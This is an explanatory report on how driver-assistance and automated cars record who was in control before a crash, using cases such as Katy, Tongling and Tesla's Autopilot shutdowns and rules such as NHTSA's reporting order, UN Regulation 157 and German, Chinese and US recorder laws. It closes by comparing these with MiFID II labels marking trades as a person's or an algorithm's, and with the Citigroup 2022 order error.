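Covering Katy News wrote that the NTSB had "independently confirmed" the override. The agency's report shows that Elluswamy quoted the pedal position correctly, and security-camera footage confirms the car's path. But the agency took the pedal position from data recovered from the car, whose sensors and software Tesla designed. The separate Volvo modules in the Tempe car offered a stronger check.

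The NTSB plans to examine how engaged the driver was and how he and the system performed. Its final report is due between June 2027 and June 2028, 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, has opened its own special investigation.

### Tongling: a takeover in the last seconds

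Butler's foot on the accelerator made the crash in Katy far worse and may have caused it. In Tongling, in the Chinese province of Anhui, the driver took over to avoid a crash that was already close. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car from the Chinese smartphone maker, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. Three days later Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data:

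| Time | Event, according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver switches on the highway assistance system; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | System gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | System tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | System warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel about 22 degrees left and presses the brake 31 per cent |
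| 22:44:26 | Wheel is about 1 degree right; brake is at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

According to the timeline, the warning came two to four seconds before the impact, and the driver took over one to three seconds before it. The times are given in whole seconds, so each interval could be almost a second shorter or longer.

A driver who first learned of the barrier from the warning could have stopped in time only if the longest reading of the timeline is right. At 116 km/h, or 32 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as a dry road normally allows, at about 8 metres per second squared, needs roughly 113 metres to stop. The SU7 covered about 60 to 120 metres in the two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, slowing from 116 to 97 km/h. Harder braking would have reduced the impact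 speed, but the driver was not slow to react, taking about two seconds at most.

The driver was in control at the moment of impact, and a log entry recording that would be correct. But the car was already heading for the barrier at motorway speed when the driver took over. Whether the driver could have prevented the crash depends mostly on what happened before the warning. This was a Level 2 system, so the driver had a duty to watch the road, and an attentive driver might have seen the roadworks well before the software detected them. How early depends on the signs, cones and lighting on the approach, which the timeline doesn't cover. The two earlier alerts suggest that the driver's attention had lapsed, but they came about 16 and 8 minutes before the obstacle warning, so they don't establish whether the driver was watching the road in the last half minute.

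Xiaomi also said that the car's automatic emergency braking responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. As in Key Largo, the designers had decided in advance what the brakes would react to. The timeline does not distinguish when the sensors first detected the obstruction from when the car issued the warning. If the software had needed several seconds to act on a detection, that would change the assessment of fault, but only the underlying data could show such a delay. Xiaomi said it had given the driving data to the police, but the company chose which figures to publish. In April China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do.

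### The 30-second window

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers and some other companies to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It treats a system as engaged if it was active at any time between 30 seconds before the start of the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system rejected it. A crash like Tongling's would therefore be reportable in the United States, although a count limited to systems that were on at the moment of impact would class it as an ordinary crash with a human driver. The Katy crash also qualifies, whatever effect the pedal had on FSD.

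For cars with Level 2 systems, a company must report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five calendar days of the company receiving notice. An allegation in a lawsuit or a news article counts as notice, so a company cannot wait to verify the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

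The 2025 amendment kept the 30-second window but extended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also stopped requiring companies to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes. Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not quite comparable.

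In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30-second window by the time it takes to hand over control and by possible "mode confusion", in which a driver is mistaken about what the system is doing. NHTSA also wanted to keep its figures comparable over time. It plans to make the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, a permanent regulation, and will reconsider the window when it does.

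A car at 70 mph travels more than half a mile in NHTSA's 30-second window. A driver who switches off the system at a motorway exit can run a red light and crash 25 seconds later for reasons unrelated to the system. The window is wide enough to catch bad handovers, but it also includes crashes like this one. That is reasonable for NHTSA's purpose, which is to find crashes that deserve a closer look. The agency describes its reporting order as an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for comparing manufacturers. Assigning fault requires the sequence of events inside the window, including when each change of control happened. UN rules require a recorder in automated cars to store those times.

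### Why Autopilot switched off just before impact

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

Many people concluded that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that it could blame the driver. Futurism argued more cautiously that the finding casts doubt on crash reports that supposedly clear the system. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* described at least 16 separate cases of a shutdown within the last second before the crash, but NHTSA had reported only an average, so some of the 16 shutdowns may have come earlier.

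A driver assistance system might switch off at that moment for several innocent reasons. The driver may look up and brake or grab the wheel. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, may take over, as it did in about half of these crashes. The software may also detect too late that it cannot handle what is ahead and abort, as it seems to have done just before the Key Largo crash. All of these are reactions to the obstacle, so they would cluster just before impact. A system designed to escape blame would show the same pattern, so the timing alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

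Other facts count against the accusation. Shutting off Autopilot about a second before impact doesn't exempt a crash from the reporting requirement, which covers systems in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The requirement also cannot be the original reason for the shutdowns, because 12 of the 16 crashes on NHTSA's lists happened before the agency first issued the order. The shutdowns were also recorded in the data, where NHTSA found them. Someone at Tesla may still have seen a benefit in being able to say that Autopilot was off, but showing that would take design documents or testimony about why the software aborts when it does, and NHTSA's summary contains neither.

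The accusation also distracts from a problem that exists whatever Tesla intended. Nobody can usefully take over a car in less than a second, so a statement that Autopilot was "not active at the time of impact" would be true of many of these crashes but would mislead people about who had been driving. Regulators and courts can prevent this by asking for the system's state throughout the approach to the crash.

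The rest of NHTSA's evidence, about the lead-up to the crashes, counts against both the drivers and Tesla. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision, although the cars had detected every driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the collision, and four of those gave none during the final period of Autopilot use. The drivers were mostly meeting the monitoring system's requirements, but they still failed to react. NHTSA noted that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

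A later NHTSA analysis of more crashes found much the same. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 incidents. It was at least five seconds in 54 per cent of them and less than two in only 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Most of these drivers had more time to react than the warning gave the driver in Tongling, but only if they were watching the road, which automation complacency makes less likely.

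### What the redacted reports reveal

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. Those fields contain much of what a reader would need to judge who was in control. A company can describe the order of events in its own words only in the narrative.

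Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its reports and withholds the other two fields in virtually all of them, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Because Tesla files about 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports, its policy largely determines what the public can learn. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The high total does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because Electrek believes that Teslas cover more miles with driver assistance than any other make, and NHTSA has declined to collect mileage under the order.

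Tesla says disclosure would harm it financially. A competitor might learn something from the software version, but it is hard to see what trade secret would justify hiding nearly every crash narrative. Under the order, companies are supposed to mark only the specific confidential passages in a narrative. NHTSA still accepts the redactions, though it says it will keep reviewing whether it can release more.

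Electrek has worked around the redactions by matching the remaining fields to local news. A report still gives the city, the month, the vehicle, the speed before the crash and the time, and if only one fatal crash fits, the match is fairly secure. By 15 October 2026 the site had identified nine fatal crashes that police and the press had described without mentioning driver assistance. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches from an ongoing investigation. One car had killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, and news outlets had called it only "a sedan". Tesla's report identifies it as a Model X with driver assistance engaged. The report also shows that Tesla holds the data from the car's event data recorder, telemetry, video and the police report, and this record of the evidence may be the most valuable part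 of the filing for a victim's lawyer.

The reports are much weaker evidence about the cause of a crash. In May 2026 Steven Alvarez, 23, died in Clute, Texas, when his Model 3 left the road and hit a disused pool complex in a park. Police initially suspected a medical episode. Electrek found a Tesla report that lists the system as "verified engaged" and the speed as 104 mph, and its article *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* takes this as confirmation that the system was on during the crash. Under the order's definition, though, a system that Alvarez had switched off 20 seconds before the crash would also count as engaged. Electrek is more careful about the cause. It considers three possibilities, all consistent with the public record: the software contributed, the reported speed is wrong, or Alvarez lost consciousness and pressed the accelerator, much as Butler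 says happened to him.

NHTSA can see the redacted fields and ask for more data, but it cannot share the confidential parts, even with state governments. Some commenters on the order also wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would delay the reports, which are useful because they arrive early. It also considered new design standards for hardware or software, such as cryptographic audit ledgers, outside the scope of a crash-reporting order. It looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news coverage and owners' complaints, and has opened an investigation into how Tesla reports its crashes.

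Electrek accuses Tesla of publishing data that make its software look good and sealing data that don't, and gives Katy as its example. A less sinister explanation for the difference between Katy and Clute is that Tesla had a suspicion to answer in Katy, where the sheriff's office had said publicly that the car was allegedly using driver assistance and the crash was national news. In Clute, neither the police nor the press had mentioned driver assistance. A company should be able to correct a misleading story, and what Elluswamy wrote about the pedal was accurate. But confidentiality cannot explain the difference, because the accelerator's position is equally confidential in both cases. Elluswamy also published only the figures that suggested Butler was responsible, and nothing about what FSD was doing as the car approached the end of the road. Xiaomi's timeline was fairer because it included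 the company's own late warning. As long as manufacturers choose which crashes to explain and which figures to release, the public will mostly see the cases in which the driver looks responsible.

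## The recorder that UN rules require in automated cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires every car with an automated lane keeping system to carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. This recorder is meant to show whether the system or the human was driving. The regulation therefore sets part of what these cars must record, instead of leaving that part to the manufacturer.

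An automated lane keeping system is a Level 3 system for motorways. It steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited it to 60 km/h. The current version, the "01 series of amendments", took effect in January 2023 and allows up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the first four supplements to this version. Only one concerns the recorder, and it only clarifies what counts as an aborted lane change. According to the page, 59 countries and other parties apply the regulation. The United States and China are not among them and have their own rules.

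The recorder's purpose narrowed while the rules were being developed. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the UN working group on recorders, quotes a mandate to store enough data "to establish the cause of any crash" and the status of both system and driver. By September 2022, the group's parent body had agreed that the main aims were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. The data could help to settle liability, but according to GlobalAutoRegs that was not the primary goal. The data that the recorder stores fit these narrower aims.

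### What the recorder stores

The recorder makes an entry each time one of these events occurs:

| Event | Detail that the entry must give |
|---|---|
| System switches on | None |
| System switches off | Whether the driver used the off switch, overrode the steering, or pressed the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
| System asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") | Planned event, such as a motorway exit; unplanned event, such as roadworks; driver unavailable, absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver pressing a pedal or using the indicator |
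| System weakens or ignores a driver's input | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre, to avoid or soften an imminent collision | Start and end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre, which the system performs if the driver does not respond or something fails badly | Start |
| Collision | Detection of the collision; trigger of the car's event data recorder |
| Severe failure | Whether it affects the system or the vehicle |
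| Lane change or deliberate lane crossing | Start and end, mostly only if an event such as a collision follows within 30 seconds; any aborted lane change |

The recorder stores the date and time with each entry. The time has a resolution of one second and must be accurate to within one second. If several entries have the same timestamp, the record must still show their order. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

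The regulation requires no other data, so the recorder need not store the car's speed, pedal positions, steering wheel angle, location, pictures, or what its sensors detected. A recorder that stored only the required data could not have resolved the argument in the Key Largo case about when the car had detected the Tahoe.

The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity, but the manufacturer has to document the capacity. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. According to a footnote, the responsible UN working party was considering a figure of 2,500 entries, equivalent to about six months of use.

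The rule on manipulation is just as general. It requires "adequate protection", for example against erasure, and lets the manufacturer choose the method. A technical service, which tests the car for approval, checks the result. Manufacturers do not have to make the record tamper-evident, though some designers of logs for AI agents try to make theirs so.

The requirements for retrieving the data are stricter. An investigator must be able to retrieve the data after an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests, even if the car has lost its main power supply. The data must be readable through the standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. A party in a lawsuit would therefore not need forensic experts to reconstruct this record, whereas the Key Largo plaintiffs needed them for Tesla's snapshot. However, the rules do not require the recorder to withstand a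 fire like the one that burned the SU7 in Tongling.

### Overrides

Under Regulation 157, as in Katy, a driver can override a system that is still active, but the regulation requires a record of the override. If the driver presses the accelerator while holding the wheel, the system switches off and the recorder logs the cause. If the driver presses it with hands off the wheel, the system stays on but must immediately issue a request to take over, and the recorder logs that request with the accelerator as its cause.

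The regulation also allows, but doesn't require, the system to weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. A car under these rules could ignore a floored accelerator with an obstacle ahead, which is roughly what Avila's family can argue the Tesla should have done. The record would show that the car had ignored the input.

The recorder may still miss a light press on the accelerator. A press triggers a request to take over only if it exceeds a "reasonable threshold", meant to exclude accidental touches, and the regulation gives no figure. McGee pressed the pedal by no more than 20 per cent in Key Largo. Whether a press that light would be recorded depends on the manufacturer's threshold.

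### Reading a log

The following invented log of a motorway drive uses the regulation's events. The third column shows who has the driving task after each entry.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:11 | System on | System |
| 08:10:30 | System off: driver used the off switch | Human |
| 08:14:05 | System on | System |
| 08:41:20 | Transition demand: unplanned event | System |
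| 08:41:31 | Minimum risk manoeuvre starts | System |
| 08:41:35 | System off: steering override | Human |
| 08:41:43 | Event data recorder triggered | Human |
| 08:41:43 | Collision detected | Human |

The line at 08:41:20, the easiest to misread, records a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The driver must respond from then on, but the system keeps driving until the driver takes over. The system began its minimum risk manoeuvre 11 seconds after the request, and the regulation normally requires it to wait at least ten. The driver took the wheel four seconds after the manoeuvre began and drove for about eight seconds before the collision.

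This is enough to reject a driver's claim that the car was driving itself when it crashed, or a manufacturer's claim that the driver had been in control for the whole approach. An insurer would next want to know why the driver took 15 seconds to respond and what the driver did in the last eight seconds, but the log doesn't record either. To find out what the driver did, the insurer would turn to the event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from around the time of a crash. If the car has a recorder that meets the UN's separate rules for those devices, it must be possible to get both records in a single download through the diagnostic port, with handover entries covering at least the last 30 seconds.

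Suppose the last three lines were different, with the steering override still at 08:41:35 but the collision at 08:41:36. If the clock cuts off fractions of a second, the true interval could be anything from a few hundredths of a second to almost two seconds. At 100 km/h the car covers less than 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so the system would have steered the car into the crash and the driver would have grabbed the wheel too late to change anything. In 1.9 seconds the car covers about 53 metres, which is enough for a driver to swerve out of a safe lane and cause the crash. The entries would be identical in both cases, and would show the human driving at the moment of impact.

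The order of the entries does not distinguish the two versions, because the override came first in both. Xiaomi's timeline of the Tongling crash has the same weakness, since it is also in whole seconds. In Tempe, the impact came 1.2 seconds after the system detected that a collision was imminent, so this recorder would have logged that whole sequence under two or three consecutive timestamps.

The rules also permit the recorder's clock to be off by one second. Within one car, this error may largely cancel out if the clock is off by the same amount at each entry. But the clocks of two cars with such recorders can differ by two seconds, which is too much to establish which car changed lanes first.

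Event data can help establish who was in control but may not be enough. They may show when the steering wheel turned, but a self-steering car's wheel also turns when the system steers. To tell whether the driver or the system turned it, an investigator would need a record of the force the driver's hands applied, or camera footage.

A newer UN regulation, covering automated driving in general, requires more data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must store time-stamped events and, around a collision, a continuous series of measurements that includes vehicle dynamics and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction that makes images mandatory from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the triggering event. In the swerve example, such images would probably show whether the lane was safe.

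UN News (2026) reported the regulation's adoption in June, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a supplement under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules. Manufacturers that stay with the older regulation could keep the simpler recorder.

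### The event data recorder in the United States

In the United States, federal rules known as Part 563 cover event data recorders, which store in detail what a car did just before and during a crash, but not who was driving. The rules set standards for the recorders that manufacturers choose to fit in light vehicles, but don't require manufacturers to fit them. NHTSA estimated that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one. Every such recorder must store 15 data elements, including three that it samples repeatedly before the crash: speed, accelerator position and whether the brake is on. If it also records the steering angle, engine speed, anti-lock braking or stability control, those data must meet the standard too. Manufacturers must make a tool for downloading the data commercially available.

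The list does not include whether a driver assistance system was on. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025), a paper for SAE's annual congress, criticises Part 563 and several other standards for lacking the detailed design requirements that automation at Levels 1 to 5 would need. SAE offers a voluntary alternative for automated cars, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which sets out a minimum set of data on the reasoning that the system may be the only source of evidence about a crash when there is no human driver.

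Until recently, the pre-crash record only had to cover five seconds, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends it to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, which gives investigators about 200 readings of the accelerator instead of about ten. NHTSA relied on a Virginia Tech study, which found that five-second recorders had missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of crashes at intersections and 88 per cent of crashes in which the car left the road. Twenty seconds would have captured the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. Without the intersection crashes, about 12 seconds would have been enough to reach that figure.

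NHTSA expects the faster sampling to help identify drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, which is one possible explanation for what happened in Katy. In Key Largo, 20 seconds of data would have covered the final stretch in which, according to Tesla, McGee was overriding the cruise control, but would not have reached back to the braking alert at 66 seconds.

Most new cars will not have to meet the longer standard for some years. The 2024 rule set a deadline of September 2027. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and larger capacitors to keep the recorder powered while it saves its data if a crash cuts off the battery. In response, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the deadline with a four-year phase-in. A quarter of a large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Advocates for Highway and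 Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that meeting the standard needs only minor software updates and a little extra memory. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million in total. That is a small amount for an industry that sells millions of cars a year in the United States, so the group's complaint has some force.

The vehicle technology group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, also opposed the delay. It asked NHTSA to adopt the IEEE's standard for a recorder that distinguishes human from machine operation. NHTSA adopted the delay as proposed. A longer record of pedal use and speed will make American crash data better evidence of what happened, but evidence of who was driving will still depend largely on what the manufacturer chooses to store.

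### Germany and China

Germany required a handover recorder before the UN did. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, covers cars with "highly or fully automated" driving functions, roughly Levels 3 and 4. Such a car must store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault.

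The car's position is useful evidence because it can show, for instance, that the driver switched the system on in a place where it was not meant to work. The UN recorder has no field for position, and car manufacturers would prefer countries not to add their own fields. Their international organisation, OICA, pointed out in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 sets no common rules on access to the data and that some countries wanted extra fields such as location.

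The German statute is much more specific about access. If the operation of the car kills or injures someone or damages property, the car's registered keeper must arrange for the data to go to third parties who need them to bring, settle or defend a claim. An injured cyclist therefore has a legal route to the handover record without first asking the manufacturer. How well this works depends on where the data are stored, because a keeper can pass on only what the keeper can obtain. The section does not specify whether the data stay in the car or go to the manufacturer's servers.

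The section also requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident of this kind. The ordinary German limitation period for claims is also three years, but it generally starts at the end of the year in which the claim arose. Data from a January crash can therefore be lost about 11 months before the victim's right to sue expires, unless someone has made a copy.

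China's equivalent is *GB 44497-2024* (2024), a mandatory national standard for data storage systems in automated driving. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Carmakers that sell automated cars in both China and Europe therefore have to meet two sets of recorder rules, and a third if they also sell in Germany.

### Level 2 cars

None of these handover recorders is compulsory in a Level 2 car. Regulation 157 applies only to automated lane keeping, section 63a only to highly and fully automated functions, and GB 44497-2024 only to automated driving. Part 563 covers almost any light vehicle with an event data recorder, including Level 2 cars, but it doesn't require the recorder to store whether the assistance system was on. The cars in Key Largo, Katy and Tongling were all Level 2, so even if all these rules had been in force at the time, none would have required a log of when the driver and the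 system took over from each other.

Level 2 cars have separate UN rules, set out in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation has a chapter on monitoring how the assistance system performs in use, but none on a data storage system like the one in Regulation 157. This omission maklittle sense for investigating what happened, because Level 2 is where the driver and the system most often act at the same time. It has some legal logic, though, since a Level 2 driver is responsible throughout and a lawmaker may therefore see no need to record who was driving.

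This may change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on recorders is discussing which driver-assistance data the UN's own event data recorder should store, and the revision is due in March 2027. In March 2026 the group chose ten readings a second over two, against the industry's objections, but a document from August still lists disagreements between governments and manufacturers over sampling rates. China regulates Level 2 under a different standard, GB 47955-2026, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists as covering only driver assistance.

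### Privacy

A recorder that helps crash investigators can also be used to monitor drivers. An anonymous commenter on NHTSA's phase-in rule noted that event data recorders collect sensitive information about speed, braking and seat belts, and asked for clear limits on who may see it. The objection applies more strongly to handover recorders, because they log ordinary journeys as well as crashes. Six months of entries show when someone tends to drive and, in Germany, where. An employer, an insurer or a former partner could want that information.

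Regulation 157 protects privacy mainly by limiting what the recorder stores. National law may also require that the entries an investigator downloads with the crash data omit the date and time of day. The download then shows only the interval between each entry and the crash, which is enough to work out who was driving. German law adds deletion periods and restricts disclosure to data that a claim requires. It makes a large exception for the authorities that punish traffic offences, which may obtain the data on request.

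In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 treats the data in an event data recorder as the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs consent, a court's authorisation or another statutory exception to access it. This protects drivers well, but it also restricts injured pedestrians, who seldom own the car. The German approach is fairer to victims because it requires the car's keeper to hand over the data to people who have a claim.

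Drivers also have reasons to want a record. A driver who was lawfully reading e-mail when a Level 3 car crashed must be able to show that the system was driving and had not issued a takeover request. If the car deleted its entries at the end of every journey, the driver would have no record to support their account if the manufacturer disputed it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise for the new UN regulation. The car must show on its own display when the automated feature was switched on and off, but data protection rules can restrict access to the exact times.

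Limits on access must also prevent tampering. The IEEE group warned NHTSA that an outsider could use the diagnostic port after a crash to copy or delete sensitive data, and proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys. Regulation 157 requires the data to be easily readable through the same port, so protection against erasure depends on how well each manufacturer separates permission to read from permission to write. The images required by the new regulation will add a privacy problem because they can show bystanders, who never agreed to ride in the car, although the requirement covers only the 14 seconds around a triggering event.

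## Stock trading: marking each order as a person's or an algorithm's

Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to label their trades as a person's or an algorithm's, whereas no recording rule requires a Level 2 car to store whether the driver or the system was acting. Under MiFID II, the EU's rules for securities markets, a firm that trades a covered share, bond or derivative must tell its national regulator which person or algorithm within the firm decided on the trade and which carried it out.

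The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the details. According to its preamble, the labels are needed so that regulators can find whoever makes these decisions, since they may be responsible for market abuse such as manipulating prices. The labels were not designed for dividing fault after an accident.

### How a firm fills in the labels

The regulation separates the investment decision (the choice to buy or sell a particular security) from the execution (where to trade, through whom and on what conditions). The annex (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) lists 65 fields for each report. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the execution.

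Suppose Anna Weber, a German fund manager born on 12 March 1984, works for a firm in Frankfurt that invests a client's savings at its own discretion. She decides to buy 5,000 shares in a carmaker and gives the order to an algorithm, which splits it up and chooses the exchanges. Each resulting purchase is a transaction of its own. For one of them, the firm would report:

| Field | Entry | Explanation |
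|---|---|---|
| 28: date and time | 2026-03-16T09:14:22.418305Z | Universal time, with room for millionths of a second |
| 30: quantity | 200 | Shares bought in this transaction |
| 57: investment decision | DE19840312ANNA#WEBER | Nationality, date of birth and the first five letters of each name, with # as filler |
| 58: branch supervising the decision-maker | DE | Country code |
| 59: execution | VWAP-EQ-07 | The firm's own code for the algorithm |
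| 60: branch supervising the executor | Blank | Does not apply to algorithms |

If the client had picked the shares, field 57 would be blank too, because it covers only decisions made within the firm. The firm can choose any identifier of up to 50 characters for an algorithm, but it must be unique to that set of code or trading strategy. The firm must use it consistently and may never reuse it for another algorithm. The report doesn't include the name of anyone who oversees the algorithm, so a regulator with questions about VWAP-EQ-07 has to ask the firm who is responsible for overseeing it.

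Each field identifies a single person or algorithm. If several people made an investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. If a person and an algorithm were both involved in the execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible. In both cases it must apply criteria it set beforehand. It might decide, for example, that the algorithm is responsible unless a trader changes its price limit after starting it. Under that rule, if Weber lowered the limit at noon, the reports on later purchases would carry her code in field 59.

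Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a firm to name whichever person or algorithm is most convenient after a loss. But the regulation lets the firm choose the criteria, and they may not identify the one that had the most influence.

The article on investment decisions has a rule for several people but none for a person and an algorithm together. If a model ranks the shares and Weber buys the top one, the firm still has to enter either her code or the algorithm's. Entering hers would suggest that she chose the carmaker, although she may have done little more than approve it.

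The label can also follow an order from one firm to another. A firm that passes on an order can leave the reporting to the receiving firm only if it also sends certain details, including the code of the person or algorithm that made any investment decision within the sending firm. According to Srinivasan, most systems of several AI agents fail to record this kind of information at each handoff.

### Orders, clocks and recent changes

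Transaction reports cover only completed trades. A separate regulation, 2017/580, requires trading venues to keep data on orders, and another, 2017/574, set standards for the clocks that firms and venues use. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, gives guidance on all three sets of rules in *Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016).

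The clock rules that took effect in 2018 depended on how a firm traded. A firm using high-frequency algorithms had to keep its clock within 100 microseconds of universal time, while a firm trading by telephone could be off by one second. The limit for most other trading was one millisecond. The clocks of two high-frequency firms could therefore differ by at most 200 microseconds, compared with two seconds for two cars with the UN recorder. Such clocks let a regulator put orders from different firms in the right sequence, which matters when an algorithm reacts to another firm's order within a few thousandths of a second.

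The rules on identifying the person or algorithm behind an investment decision have been stable. Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* lists no known changes to the article since January 2018, and the FCA's document of the same title shows the same article in the British regulator's handbook. In June 2025 ESMA decided not to propose amendments to the rules on transaction reports and order data, as RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) explains. That month the EU also published similar labelling rules for crypto-asset firms, which Springlex (2025) reproduces.

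ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends a single framework in which firms report each transaction once, instead of under several overlapping laws. It leaves the choice of data fields for later, so one or both labels may be changed or dropped. According to Linklaters, a law firm, ESMA also proposes discouraging national regulators from acting on errors in certain fields and requiring firms to correct reports from only the past three years, instead of five.

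### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but the firm sold $1.4 billion worth. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost to the second.

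A tool that could have built the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order management system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then looked at the field that normally showed the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the system had substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

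Next, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block should have flagged the total value of the basket, but because market data was missing, it produced only a message at the bottom of the list that the value could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". A last window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

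The orders went to an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in line with the usual trading volume. The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's intention | – | $58 million |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by that system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
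| Accepted for execution by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available for execution | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The blocks, the algorithm's slow pace and the trader's cancellation kept 99.7 per cent of the basket's value off the market, but the remaining 0.3 per cent was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

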